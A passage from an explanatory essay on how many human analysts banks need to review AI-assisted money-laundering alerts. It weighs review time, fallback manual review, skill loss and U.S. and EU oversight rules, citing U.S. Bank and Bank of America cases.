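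The right number of analysts depends on whether six minutes is enough for a review, which the bank can find out only by testing how many errors analysts catch at different speeds. If it sets the headcount first and lets that determine the review time, it repeats what U.S. Bank did when it limited its alerts to the number its investigators could handle. This is very tempting because the bank is certain to save on salaries this year, whereas it may never discover the launderers it missed.

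Smaller teams also leave a bank exposed when the tool fails. The National Law Review lists tested fallback processes among the safeguards in the framework, and the obvious fallback for AI-assisted review is manual review. At ten minutes per alert, the team of 24 could review 60% of a normal day's alerts without AI, and the team of 12 only 30%. Even that would require the remaining analysts to still know how to investigate an alert from scratch, which is less likely if the bank has let its most experienced people go and the others have mostly read AI summaries.

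A bank could cut drafting jobs and move some of the drafters into review, where their knowledge of how the work goes wrong would be useful, but the OCC's framework doesn't require it to. In the EU, the duty to give overseers the "necessary support" arguably includes giving them enough time, but courts and regulators have yet to decide how much is enough. The duty won't apply to consumer lending until the end of 2027. Supervisors sometimes punish understaffing, as they did at Bank of America, but that penalty came after alerts had piled up for years.
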